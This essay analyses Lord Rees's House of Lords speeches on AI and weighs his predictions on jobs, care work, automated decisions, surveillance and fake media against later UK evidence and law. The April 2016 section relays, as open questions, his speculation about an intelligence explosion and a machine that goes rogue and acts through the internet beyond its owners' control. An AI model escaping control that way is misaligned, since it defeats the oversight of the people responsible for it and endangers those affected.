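# Lord Rees of Ludlow's House of Lords speeches on AI risk, 2017–2024

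## Martin Rees in the House of Lords and his position in 2016

Martin Rees, Lord Rees of Ludlow, is a British astrophysicist and a life peer in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. He is a crossbencher, meaning he belongs to no political party. *Highlights from the House of Lords digital understanding debate* (2017), a write-up by the charity Doteveryone of one debate he joined, refers to him only as "the Astronomer Royal", the honorary post he held at the time. He also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge University that studies dangers, including AI, that could end humanity or bring down civilisation. In the November 2018 *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, the Labour peer Lord Browne called the centre Rees's "brainchild" and mentioned that three of its researchers would be in Geneva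 that week for talks on autonomous weapons.

Since April 2016, Rees has made at least six speeches in the Lords that deal with AI. Their text is in Hansard, the official, lightly edited record of what members say in Parliament. He made at least three of them in take-note debates, which can have little effect.

A take-note debate starts when a member moves that the House "takes note" of a subject or a report. Other members speak and a minister replies, but the House can agree to the motion without committing the government to anything. Lord Ravensdale's motion of July 2023 covered "the ongoing development of advanced artificial intelligence", its risks and possible ways to regulate it (Hansard, 2023). The purpose of such a debate, according to UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), is for members to use their experience and "draw the government's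 attention to concerns".

Attention sometimes gets results, but slowly, and mostly when a committee has done the groundwork. The November 2018 motion concerned a report by the Lords select committee on AI (Hansard, 2018). A follow-up report in December 2020 recommended a Cabinet committee to commission and approve a five-year national AI strategy. When the Lords debated the follow-up in May 2022, Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the original committee, said that ministers had rejected the Cabinet committee but had committed to publishing a strategy (Hansard, 2022). The written recommendation probably did more to win that commitment than anyone's speech.

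The first and latest of Rees's speeches were in an even lighter form of debate, the Question for Short Debate. A member puts a question to the government, others speak briefly, and a minister answers, with no motion to agree to. In June 2026, the question was what ministers thought of the case for a "cross-sector AI regulation bill" (Hansard, 2026). Members had no such bill before them, although Rees's speech also circulates under the heading "AI Regulation Bill".

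| Date | Occasion and subject |
|---|---|
| 13 April 2016 | Question for Short Debate on technology and jobs: self-taught machines, driverless cars, an intelligence explosion |
| 7 September 2017 | Take-note debate on digital understanding: facial recognition, algorithms nobody can explain, carers |
| 12 October 2017 | Speech on machines, jobs and care work |
| 19 November 2018 | Take-note debate on the select committee's AI report: decisions by algorithm, surveillance, fake video, jobs |
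| 24 July 2023 | Take-note debate on advanced AI, its risks and its regulation |
| 4 June 2026 | Question for Short Debate on an AI bill: breakdown or sabotage of linked networks |

Rees's September 2017 speech is easy to miss because the debate was nominally about how well the British public understands digital technology. He spent much of his time on the information machines hold about people and the decisions they make about them. He asked whether anyone would be happy for a stranger on a train to identify them with facial recognition software (Hansard, 2017). He also said that people who have a request denied "should be entitled to be told the reason", but admitted this would be difficult because machine learning produces algorithms that seem reliable but that no human understands. He returned to these themes in November 2018.

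The count of six is a minimum, because Rees may also have said something about AI in three other debates. He spoke on 14 November 2023 in the debate on the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, and Lord Holmes followed him with a speech on technology (*King's Speech*). The Lords also held take-note debates on AI in May 2022 and on 21 November 2024, the second of which is recorded in Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

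Rees did not speak about AI in two other debates. On 31 October 2024, in *Science and Technology*, Rees (2024) talked about scientific careers: the insecurity of academic life, the labour of applying for grants, and the loss of doctors from Africa. On 22 March 2024, the Lords held a second reading debate on the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, proposed by Lord Holmes of Richmond. In the version he described in Hansard, the bill would have set up an AI authority to look for gaps between existing regulators. UK Parliament's list of 21 speakers for that debate does not include Rees.

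### The speech of April 2016

The 2016 debate began with a question from the Conservative peer Lord Borwick about a report by the consultancy Deloitte, *Technology and people: The great job-creating machine*. Deloitte's economists had found that technology created more jobs than it destroyed over the previous 144 years. Hansard's *Lords Chamber* (2016) records an advisory limit of six minutes per member, so Rees had very little time to argue for his claims. He opened by asking, roughly, whether AI would follow the historical pattern or whether "it might really be different next time". He also discussed jobs and redistribution, which he took further in October 2017. The rest of the speech went well beyond the report's subject.

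Rees started with the board game go. A month earlier, a program built by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Rees cared about how the program had become good. IBM's earlier chess computer had depended on experts to program it, whereas the go program had analysed a large number of games and then played against itself. Rees called this a breakthrough in "generalised machine learning". The contrast is fair, though the 2016 program still began from games that humans had played. Its successor a year later, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone. In his November 2018 speech, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, Rees (2018) cited AlphaGo Zero as a case of a goal reached several years before its makers had thought possible.

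Rees then described the same kind of learning in other fields. Computers learned to recognise dogs, cats and faces from millions of images, which is not how babies do it, and learned to translate from millions of pages of multilingual European Union documents. But he thought progress was patchy. A robot was still clumsier than a child at moving the pieces on a real chessboard, and could not tie a shoelace. These remarks are a useful baseline because they show that in 2016 he saw the limits more in physical skill than in calculation.

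Rees used the driverless car as his example of a machine that has to act in the physical world. If something appears on a crowded road, can the car tell whether it is a paper bag, a dog or a child? Rees's "likely answer" was that its judgment would never be perfect but would be better than the average driver's. He thought the remaining accidents would still create a "legal minefield". A human driver who makes a mistake is the obvious person to blame, but responsibility for a software error might fall on the driver, the owner or the designer, and Rees did not say which he favoured. Driverless cars could therefore reduce the total number of deaths and still leave the victims of the remaining crashes with nobody clearly liable.

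Only after this did he turn to the more distant future, and he half apologised for it as an indulgence. Smartphones would have seemed like magic twenty years earlier, he said, so people thinking about the middle of the century should keep their minds open, "or at least ajar", to what sounded like science fiction. (He used the same phrase about open minds, and the same example of the smartphone, in June 2026.)

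The science fiction Rees had in mind was the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design ever more capable machines. The argument is that designing AI takes intelligence, so a machine that matched human ability could do it and might produce a somewhat better machine, which would in turn be better at design. If each step makes the next one easier, progress could outpace human engineers. Rees attributed the idea to "some AI evangelists" and did not say he believed it.

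Rees added an analogy with nuclear physics: a nuclear explosion is easier to create than to control, and an intelligence explosion might be too. The comparison implies that people may learn to create an intelligence explosion well before they learn to control one. It gives no reason to think that an intelligence explosion is possible, and Rees was careful to qualify the thought with "maybe" and to finish with "even if it could be developed".

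Rees then wondered whether a machine that developed its own will would remain obedient or "go rogue", and whether it could get into the internet and the household and industrial devices connected to it, and so act on the outside world. He left these questions unanswered, but reported that some people thought AI already needed guidelines for responsible innovation, as biotechnology does, while others thought the worry premature by several decades. He attributed the first view to "some AI pundits" in 2016 and to "many experts" by November 2018. By June 2026 Rees (2026), in *AI Regulation Bill*, was less concerned about a takeover by superintelligence, a machine that exceeds human intellectual ability in every area, than about failures in networks.

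Rees tried to reconcile the two camps by saying that they disagreed only about "the rate, not the direction, of travel". He said few people doubted that machines would overtake more and more distinctively human abilities.

This central claim of the speech is only partly convincing. It works for individual abilities such as translation, driving and diagnosis, since sceptics and enthusiasts in 2016 could both expect machines to acquire more of them. But Rees also said it was undecided whether machines would remain idiots savants, brilliant at single tasks and useless elsewhere, or would develop "truly versatile intelligences". That is a disagreement about what kind of machines AI will eventually produce. Someone who expects a large collection of narrow tools has no particular reason to fear a machine that goes rogue, now or in 2060, while someone who expects versatile machines has reason to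 start on guidelines early. Rees's answer was that the social consequences would be hard to cope with "either way". That is a reasonable case for paying attention, but it leaves open what a government should prepare for.

The members who spoke after Rees responded to different parts of his speech. Lord Patten had read in a newspaper headline that week that driverless cars would not catch on, and said it was better to listen to Rees on the subject. He then urged ministers to avoid new policies and strategies and "just let it happen", though Rees had asked for nearly the opposite, that the subject be high on the agenda. The Bishop of Derby wondered whether he counted as an AI evangelist, then argued that technology is never neutral and that society needs somewhere to debate the values behind it. Replying for the government in *Technology and People*, Neville-Rolfe (2016) began by thanking members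 for discussing the opportunities and, "rightly", some of the challenges.

### Expectations and requests

Rees's speeches contain both expectations, which are statements about what will or may happen, and requests for a government to do something. Expectations can be checked against events, and requests against later policy.

The driverless-car passage includes the sentence "Machine errors will occur, but not as often as human error." This is an expectation rather than a request, because it makes a claim about the future that events could prove wrong and doesn't ask any minister to act. One could check it by comparing the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers on similar roads. If Rees had added that Parliament should make the manufacturer liable, that would have been a request, and one could check in the statute book whether it had been met.

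Much of Rees's 2016 speech makes no prediction. He raises the possibility of a rogue machine only in questions, and mentions the intelligence explosion only as something other people talk about. It would therefore be wrong to credit or fault him according to whether a machine ever escapes its owners' control. He was telling the Lords, correctly, that serious people were worried.

The larger difficulty in judging Rees's predictions is that he gave almost no dates and no probabilities. In 2016 he expected the changes to work "in coming decades" and the stranger possibilities somewhere towards mid-century. In 2018 he said it would be rash to predict how far AI would transform life over the next twenty years. In 2026 he called the catastrophe he feared "not improbable", which could mean a chance of one in ten or of one in two. "Coming decades", counted from April 2016, must run to at least 2036.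 By December 2026 any one of his expectations may have come true, but if it has not, it is usually still open. Even bad crash figures for driverless cars in 2017 would not have refuted his sentence about machine errors. Any tally therefore tilts in his favour, because it can include his correct predictions now but hardly any of his wrong ones.

Rees was also not alone in expecting this. He himself said that few doubted machines would overtake more human abilities, and in the same debate the Labour peer Lord Giddens forecast upheaval in work, medicine and education at unprecedented speed. When such a widely shared expectation comes true, it shows that Rees agreed with informed opinion, but not that he was ahead of it.

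A policy that matches a request in one of Rees's speeches may not have resulted from it, particularly when several other peers, a select committee and a few campaign groups had asked for the same thing. Requests also have to be definite enough to check. His closing appeal in 2016, that AI be "high on our agenda", is so vague that almost any government with an AI strategy would satisfy it. The entitlement to reasons that he called for in September 2017 is much easier to test, because we can check whether the law gives that right to people refused something by a machine.

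## October 2017: machines, jobs and care work

Rees spoke most fully about work on 12 October 2017, in a take-note debate on the future of work. The motion covered "globalisation, technology and demographic change" and how policy should respond (Hansard, 2017). Speakers after the opener had five minutes each. Lord Knight of Weymouth, the Labour peer who moved the motion, expected new work to eventually make up for lost work, but said nobody knew how long the gap would last. Lord Giddens was gloomier, quoting an estimate by the Bank of England's chief economist that 15 million UK jobs, about half the total, were under threat.

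Rees began with his question from 2016, whether things are different this time. According to Hansard's *Future of Work* (2017), he expected machines to take over more and more of manufacturing and retail distribution, along with routine legal work, routine accountancy, medical diagnostics and "even surgery". He thought plumbing and gardening would be among the hardest jobs to automate. His reasoning seems to be that computers are good with routine information and robots are bad with cluttered physical surroundings. That explains his view of plumbing but not of surgery, which is at least as physical, and in none of these speeches did he say why surgery would be automated first.

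Rees made a separate argument about lorry drivers, comparing them with airline pilots. An aircraft flies mostly on autopilot, and the pilot is there for emergencies. But a pilot who has nothing to do for 99% of the time never builds up the thousands of hours at the controls that earlier pilots had, and so is less prepared when an emergency comes. Rees expected similar trouble during the change to driverless lorries. He guessed that the public would accept them only in limited city-centre areas where they had the roads to themselves, or maybe on motorways.

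This is probably the most useful idea in the speech, and it applies well beyond lorries. A law firm that gives its routine work to software takes away the work junior lawyers learn from, and may later run short of competent senior lawyers.

Rees then said that the digital revolution makes an elite very rich and that a healthy society would have to redistribute that wealth. He opposed spending it on a universal income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, because the practical problems were well known and the social disadvantages, which he didn't specify, were "severe". He preferred to fund jobs in which the human element is crucial and demand already exceeds supply, "above all, carers for the old".

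Rees's evidence was that the rich, the only people with a real choice, want human carers rather than machines. He concluded that any progressive government should provide for everyone the kind of life and work that the better-off choose. The argument is only partly convincing, because it shows that people want human carers but not that anyone wants to be one, and the better-off rarely choose care work as a career. Care jobs could absorb redundant accountants only if they offered much higher pay and status. Rees did ask for both the number and the status of carers to rise "vastly".

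Rees wanted some of these carers to be good with computers. He said the benefits system expected lonely, elderly or disabled people to claim online, and they would have no peace of mind unless somebody could help when something went wrong. He also wanted more gardeners in public parks, more custodians and a revival of crafts, and cited celebrity chefs as evidence that a craft could gain esteem. He asked how far any of this was possible under "the current mantra of austerity and the small state".

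Near the end, he said that countries in the Far East had developed through cheap manufacturing, but that countries in the Middle East and Africa could not do the same if robots made it economic for rich countries to bring their factories home. He warned that this would strain international relations and make migration harder to control. As with most of his warnings, he gave no date, and he did not repeat this one in his speeches of 2018, 2023 and 2026. He closed by asking for better provision for lifelong learning.

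### How the jobs passage changed

| Speech | Work at risk | What to do with the wealth |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | Manufacturing, routine law and accountancy, diagnostics, surgery | Guarantee a living wage and expand public service jobs |
| October 2017 | Adds retail distribution | Pay for carers rather than a universal income |
| November 2018 | Adds computer coding | Aim for Scandinavian-level welfare |
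| July 2023 | Singles out legal work | Reserve the revenue for carers |
| June 2026 | White-collar work, including law, accountancy and surgery | No proposal |

Rees had already called for "massive redistribution" in the 2016 debate. Over the next seven years, the main change in his position was how he wanted to spend the money.

Rees added coding to the list in November 2018, four years before ChatGPT, placing it between accountancy and diagnostics in a speech otherwise largely about surveillance and decisions by algorithm. It was a good addition, but he gave no reason for it. He did explain the change he made in July 2023, when he said ChatGPT had made legal work "especially vulnerable". The legal literature is vast but self-contained, he said, so a machine can digest all of it (Hansard, 2023).

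Rees's claim about jobs weakened over the same period. In 2018 he said machines could "replace" many white-collar jobs. In 2023 he said they could "supplement, if not replace" them, which is much harder to prove wrong because any tool that helps a worker supplements the job. By June 2026 he described this as "welcome" and no longer mentioned carers or redistribution. The debate that day was about regulation, which may fully explain the omission.

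### What ministers answered

Viscount Younger of Leckie, replying for the Conservative government in 2017, said that a shift driven by technology had eliminated 800,000 jobs and created 3.5 million over the previous fifteen years. He praised Rees by name for recognising the human element in care. Rees had asked about people whose job is care, but according to Hansard, Younger went straight on to the flexibility needed by "carers who are in work", meaning people with a job who also look after someone. He did not mention redistribution or a universal income.

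In 2018 Rees asked the minister, Lord Henley, whether "the earnings of robots" could pay for Scandinavian-level welfare, with the demand for carers fully met. Henley did not answer, though he did warn the House that he could not reach every point. He mentioned Rees once, on the rashness of predicting the next twenty years. On jobs, he cited a Deloitte analysis which found that between 2001 and 2015 jobs at low risk of automation had grown faster than jobs at high risk, and that the new jobs paid better.

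Viscount Camrose at least responded to Rees's worry about the labour market in July 2023. His evidence, recorded in Hansard, was a World Economic Forum survey in which 25% of organisations expected AI to lead to job losses and 50% expected it to create job growth. This is weaker than it sounds, because the percentages are of employers, not jobs. If half of all employers each add two posts and a quarter each cut two hundred, employment falls heavily. The figures are also only expectations, given less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Camrose conceded that there would be disruption but did not address the idea of reserving revenue for carers.

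### The expectations against the evidence

Rees's list has been more accurate about what machines can do than about who has lost a job. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026) cites an October 2025 test of AI models on more than 1,300 tasks drawn from real professional work. The best model's work was as good as or better than a human expert's in nearly half of cases. Those tasks were tidier than most real work, but models have improved a great deal since.

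The most striking employment figure is for coding. The number of people aged 16 to 24 working in UK computer programming fell by 44% in 2024, when employment in the digital sector dropped for the first time in a decade. According to the assessment, the fall in young programmers cannot be attributed directly to AI. The timing supports that caution, because AI agents that carry out long programming tasks by themselves mostly arrived after 2024.

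The UK evidence on lawyers and accountants is indirect and consists largely of job adverts, which researchers sort by "exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could in principle do. McKinsey, a consultancy cited in the assessment, found that between 2022 and 2025 adverts fell by 38% in highly exposed occupations and by 21% in less exposed ones. In a King's College London paper, Klein Teeselink found a smaller effect: adverts fell by 3.9% for each standard deviation of extra exposure. The fall began about seven months after ChatGPT's release and was concentrated in well-paid occupations, which fits Rees's list. But adverts were back at their original level after around 20 months, which is evidence against a permanent loss of work.

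Rising interest rates are a rival explanation. They began to rise early in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and especially hurt finance, information and professional services, which are also the sectors most exposed to AI. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab made this argument about the United States in 2025, and their October 2026 analysis still found no clear sign that AI had affected employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In April 2026 the government told the Lords that hiring was falling faster in exposed occupations but that AI's part in this remained unclear, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

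Employers themselves attribute few job losses to AI. Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, cites an official survey in which 4% of firms using AI said they had cut staff because of it. Only 23% of firms used AI, so that is under 1% of all firms. In another survey, firms reported little effect on employment so far and expected only a minor reduction in the coming years.

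Jobs are also disappearing for other reasons. ONS (2026), the UK's statistics office, put the number of employees on payrolls at 30.2 million after a general fall over two years, and its first estimate for August 2026 showed a further drop of 26,000. Hospitality, where AI can do relatively little, accounted for 53% of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. Norman (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns youth jobs crisis risks leaving 'lasting scars'* that in November 2026 a Bank of England rate-setter described the jobs market as "stuck in low gear". Most likely, AI has started to reduce hiring in some office jobs, particularly for beginners, and the effect is still small compared with that of an ordinary slump. But most of these studies use data from 2025 or earlier, so they could easily miss a change that came with the models of 2026.

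Evidence on the other jobs Rees named is thinner. He first mentioned call centres in 2018, as places where jobs had already gone. The government's assessment reports that AI can speed up IT support, which is related work, by 44% in one study and 20% in another, but it has no count of call-centre posts. Faster work could mean fewer staff or shorter queues. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market* rates skilled trades as less exposed than office work, as Rees did. This barely tests his expectation, because the institute also reasoned from what the work involves.

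Surgery looks like the weakest item on his list, because British hospitals use surgical robots as instruments that surgeons control, not as replacements for surgeons.

Drivers still have their jobs, as Rees expected in 2017. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 to authorise self-driving vehicles in Great Britain, and the full system is planned for 2027. Rees's guess that the public would accept driverless vehicles only on separate roads or motorways looks too cautious, at least for cars. In San Francisco and Phoenix, people pay to ride in Waymo's driverless taxis on ordinary streets. But Rees was talking about lorries, which are heavier and may take longer.

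### Carers, robot earnings and retraining

In November 2017, a month after Rees's speech, the Lords discussed a report on care workers by the academic Dr Hayes. She noted that about a third of them got no basic induction training before looking after vulnerable people. According to the Institute of Employment Rights' *Lords discuss "valuable" IER report on collective bargaining in social care*, she proposed sectoral collective bargaining, in which unions and employers settle pay and conditions for a whole industry. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for a similar arrangement, a negotiating body for adult social care in England, and the government plans the first pay agreement for 2028. Rees may therefore get part of what he asked for, more than ten years after his speech, through a policy that he never mentioned and that labour lawyers and unions developed.

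The shortage of carers has barely changed. Skills for Care, which collects workforce figures for England, estimated that adult social care had about 110,000 vacancies in 2017–18 and 111,000 in 2024–25. The vacancy rate fell slightly, from about 8% to 7%, because the workforce grew. Much of the recent growth came from recruiting abroad, and the government closed the visa route to new overseas care workers in July 2025. There is little sign that people are leaving automated jobs for better-paid caring ones, as Rees had in mind.

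The UK has no tax on automation that pays for carers or a universal income. When a Labour MP asked in November 2026 what ministers were doing about AI and jobs, the reply in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026) listed a taskforce, several training schemes and an extra £23 million for an AI Economics Institute to study the effects, but no new tax or income scheme.

Paying for Rees's plan would also be harder than he acknowledged. The former Cabinet minister Darren Jones warned in September 2026 that automation could reduce tax revenue and raise welfare costs at the same time, according to International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026). The sectors most exposed to AI also pay the most tax, according to the headline of City AM's *Britain's most AI-exposed sectors foot biggest tax bill*. A government that loses the income tax of lawyers and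 programmers would have to collect the "earnings of robots" from company profits. In the 2023 speech where he asked for reserved revenue, Rees also complained that multinational conglomerates move between jurisdictions to evade fair taxation. He did not connect the two points, but such evasion would make it much harder to raise the revenue his plan needs.

Policy has moved furthest on retraining, at least in volume. The government wants to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030 and says every adult can take free courses. According to a minister in Hansard's *Employment* (2026), it had reached 1.7 million by July 2026, which leaves 8.3 million for the remaining four and a half years. Another peer cited reports that most courses on the government's skills website charge fees and that some are tied to particular products. The minister promised to look at quality. Two months later, Grant (2026),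 in *Building an AI-ready workforce*, still found that UK workers lacked the skills to adopt AI in a transformative way.

These courses mostly help people use AI in office jobs. Rees wanted something larger, since his plan depends on people moving out of automated occupations into different ones. The closest match is the Lifelong Learning Entitlement, a student loan scheme for adults in England up to the age of 60, planned to cover courses from January 2027. An accountant who retrained under it would normally have to repay the loan.

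## November 2018: surveillance, fakes and decisions made by algorithms

On 19 November 2018 the Lords debated *AI in the UK* (2018), a report published that April by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. According to the law firm Cooley (2018), the committee thought a general law on AI would be inappropriate for the time being and preferred to leave AI to the regulators of each sector. It also recommended a cross-sector code of five ethical principles, a voluntary scheme for telling consumers when AI makes significant decisions about them, and a Law Commission inquiry into liability for harm (UK Parliament, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee*, 2018).

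Rees called the report "timely and balanced" and did not ask for tougher regulation. He spoke about what software might do to individuals, apart from his passage on jobs and some closing thoughts on whether machines would ever count as intelligent beings.

### Reasons that people can see and contest

Rees began by saying that engineers cannot always track down a bug in an AI system, and that this will worry people if the system's decisions have grave consequences for them. He gave the examples of a prison sentence, a recommendation for surgery and a poor credit rating. In each case, he said, people would want reasons that were "accessible to us and contestable by us", and could fairly be uneasy about leaving the decision to an algorithm alone, even with strong evidence that machines did better on average.

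This goes further than his September 2017 speech, in which he said only that people should be told why they had been refused, because a person can know the reason for a refusal and still have nobody to complain to.

Making a program more accurate can make its decisions harder to contest. Durham police used a program called HART to help decide which arrested people to offer rehabilitation instead of prosecution. In *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023), the Supreme Court judge Lord Sales cited research that found HART "more accurate than experienced police officers" at predicting what offenders would do. HART took a vote among 509 decision trees, each a branching series of questions about a person's record and circumstances. It labelled someone "high risk" because most of the trees had voted for that label, and it is hard to see how anyone could dispute that reason. People could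 dispute the reasons behind a simpler program that added up points for past convictions, but it would miss any patterns the trees had found in combinations of facts. How much accuracy is lost depends on the task. Simple models are often nearly as accurate as complex ones on tables of ordinary records, such as credit histories, but much less accurate on medical scans.

If a machine gets 50 decisions in 1,000 wrong and a human gets 100 wrong, having a human decide every case again from the same file would probably increase the number of mistakes. An appeal helps when it brings in information the machine didn't have, for instance that the unpaid debt on the file belongs to somebody else. So the right to contest a decision is most valuable to people whose records are wrong or whose circumstances are unusual, and much less valuable as a general second opinion.

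Rees arguably held machines to a standard that humans do not meet, since a loan officer's stated reasons may be excuses made up afterwards. I think this objection weakens his contrast between humans and machines more than his demand for reasons. Even an excuse can help the applicant, who can check it against the facts and show that it is false.

Hansard shows that Rees repeated this passage word for word in July 2023, from the prison sentence to the "usurped" humans, leaving out only the mention of bugs.

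### Personal records, fake videos and malicious use

Rees's other warnings were predictions about privacy and deception. He said that records of our movements, health, finances and dealings with other people would be in the cloud, managed by a "multinational quasi-monopoly", and that companies' access to the data was already shifting power away from governments. He repeated his example of a stranger on a train who could identify you by your face, and added two worries: fake videos so convincing that nobody could trust visual evidence, and machines with enough information about you to write emails that seemed to come from you.

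More than one company holds the quasi-monopoly Rees described. In 2025 the UK's competition regulator found that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of the British cloud market. Rees had already switched to the plural, "quasi-monopolies", in 2023. It is harder to check whether power has moved from governments to companies, because the same technology strengthens both. Rees partly acknowledged this when he said AI could let China run the kind of planned economy Marx could only have dreamed of.

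He also summarised *The Malicious Use of AI*, a report of February 2018 to which colleagues of his at Cambridge and Oxford had contributed. It had three concerns, by his account:

- AI would make existing kinds of cyberattack easier, so more people could carry them out.
- It could help with physical attacks, for instance by coordinated drones, and attackers could target the software of driverless cars.
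- It could make misinformation and surveillance better targeted.

Rees concluded that the arms race between cybercriminals and defenders would become "still more expensive and vexatious". That concern looks well founded. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations.

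### Lord Henley's reply

Replying for the government, Lord Henley addressed ethics by citing a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which would look for gaps in the regulation of data and AI and advise ministers on them. Lord Freyberg had asked whether a recent code of conduct should be compulsory. Henley said it was voluntary for now and that the government would consider how to enforce it. He did not mention contesting an algorithm's decision, identifying strangers or fake video.

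To warn against bad regulation, he told the story of the man who had to walk in front of early motor cars with a red flag, until governments "rapidly realised" this was a mistake. In fact, governments were slow to drop the rule. Parliament imposed it in 1865 for steam engines on the roads, and still required someone to walk in front until 1896.

The Bishop of Oxford, a founding member of the centre's board, complained in the July 2023 debate that it had never had an independent legal footing and had become less and less central to the government's thinking (Hansard). The government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024.

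### The law on automated decisions

When Rees spoke in 2018, people in Britain already had part of what he wanted. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since that May, and the UK kept its own version after Brexit. Article 22 largely prohibited organisations from using computers alone to make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people, according to the law firm Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*. Where an exception allowed such a decision, the person affected could generally contest it. Rees did not mention Article 22 in 2018 or in 2023.

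The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The change does not apply to decisions made before that date.

| | Before 5 February 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decision by computer alone | Banned unless a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented | Generally allowed, with safeguards |
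| The same, using health or other sensitive data | Tighter limits | Still tighter limits |
| What the person can do | Put their case, get a human to step in, contest the decision | The same, with an express duty to provide information about the decision |
| Decision with meaningful human involvement | Not covered | Not covered |

These rules apply differently to Rees's three examples. A lender can now let software refuse a loan without relying on one of the old exceptions, though many lenders could already use the exception for contracts. A recommendation for surgery uses health data, so the tighter limits apply if no doctor is meaningfully involved. The rules don't cover a prison sentence, even if the judge has read a computer's risk score, because the judge passes the sentence.

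Police and other law enforcement bodies have parallel rules in the *Data Protection Act 2018*. They can withhold the safeguards, including information about the decision and the right to contest it, when necessary to avoid prejudicing an investigation or the execution of a penalty, among other reasons. A human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, but the person concerned may never learn enough to challenge it.

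The government's reasons were mostly economic. The Act is meant to promote innovation and growth and make things easier for organisations, while still protecting people's rights, according to Boys & Maughan's *ICO Updates Guidance on the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The government described the new rules as a "more permissive framework", as quoted in the law firm Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*. The industry body techUK supported them, arguing that most automated decisions are low-risk. Its example was initial credit eligibility checks, though Rees had mentioned a poor credit rating in the same sentence as prison.

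Public Law Project, a legal charity, told MPs that the bill removed people's existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data were involved. In *Briefing*, written for the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, delli Santi (2025) called for the protections to include partly automated decisions, which the existing law did not cover. That change would have covered the judge with the risk score. In the Lords, one speaker said that people affected by these decisions often did not know that a computer had been involved (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024)).

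On balance the law has moved away from Rees's position. The duty to provide information brings it closer, but most of the right to contest already existed, while the general permission to automate is new. The Act also does not expressly require anyone to give a person the reasons for a decision. It requires "information about decisions", which a company might read as little more than a notice that software had decided. Ministers can require more through regulations. They can also use regulations to declare that a type of decision does have meaningful human involvement, which would exempt it from the safeguards. Much will depend on guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, which began consulting on a new version in March 2026.

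### Police and live facial recognition

Rees worried about strangers identifying people by face, but the main legal argument in Britain has been about the police. They use live facial recognition, software that compares the faces of passers-by on a camera feed with a list of wanted people. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. Parliament passed no statute in response, and forces wrote more detailed policies of their own. In its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch complains that the technology has spread through police forces and private companies without specific legislation to govern it.

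In a six-month trial in Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people passed live facial recognition cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The Metropolitan Police planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5% on the year before, but gives no comparison with similar places without cameras. The arrests are decent evidence that the system finds wanted people, but without that comparison the fall in crime is weak evidence that it deters anyone.

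The software has also made mistakes, such as confusing Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson in central London (CMS, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*). He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in the High Court of Justice and lost in April 2026 (*The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*, 2026). The court found the policy compatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly (Local Government Lawyer, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*). But Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that the judges considered only whether the written policy limited police discretion enough to count as law, not whether scanning crowds is a good idea.

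A statute on police use of biometrics may be coming. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office promised a response within 12 weeks. The response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), appeared on 4 November 2026, almost nine months after the consultation closed. Under the proposals, police could use live facial recognition only where they believed wanted people might be present, and their software would have to have passed independent tests for bias. A new watchdog could seek an injunction against a force that broke the rules. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called the technology the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching, and said clear laws would give the public confidence in it.

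Big Brother Watch wanted the Metropolitan Police to stop using facial recognition cameras until Parliament had legislated. The government has instead paid to triple the number of camera vans while it prepares the law. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also listed what was missing, including how to measure proportionality and whether the watchdog would have enough money. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to present its Police Reform Bill, which will contain the new rules. Eight days later the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026).

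### The stranger on the train

Rees's example has come true almost literally. In 2024 two Harvard students connected camera glasses to PimEyes, a face search website open to anyone, and used them to identify strangers, including some on the Boston subway.

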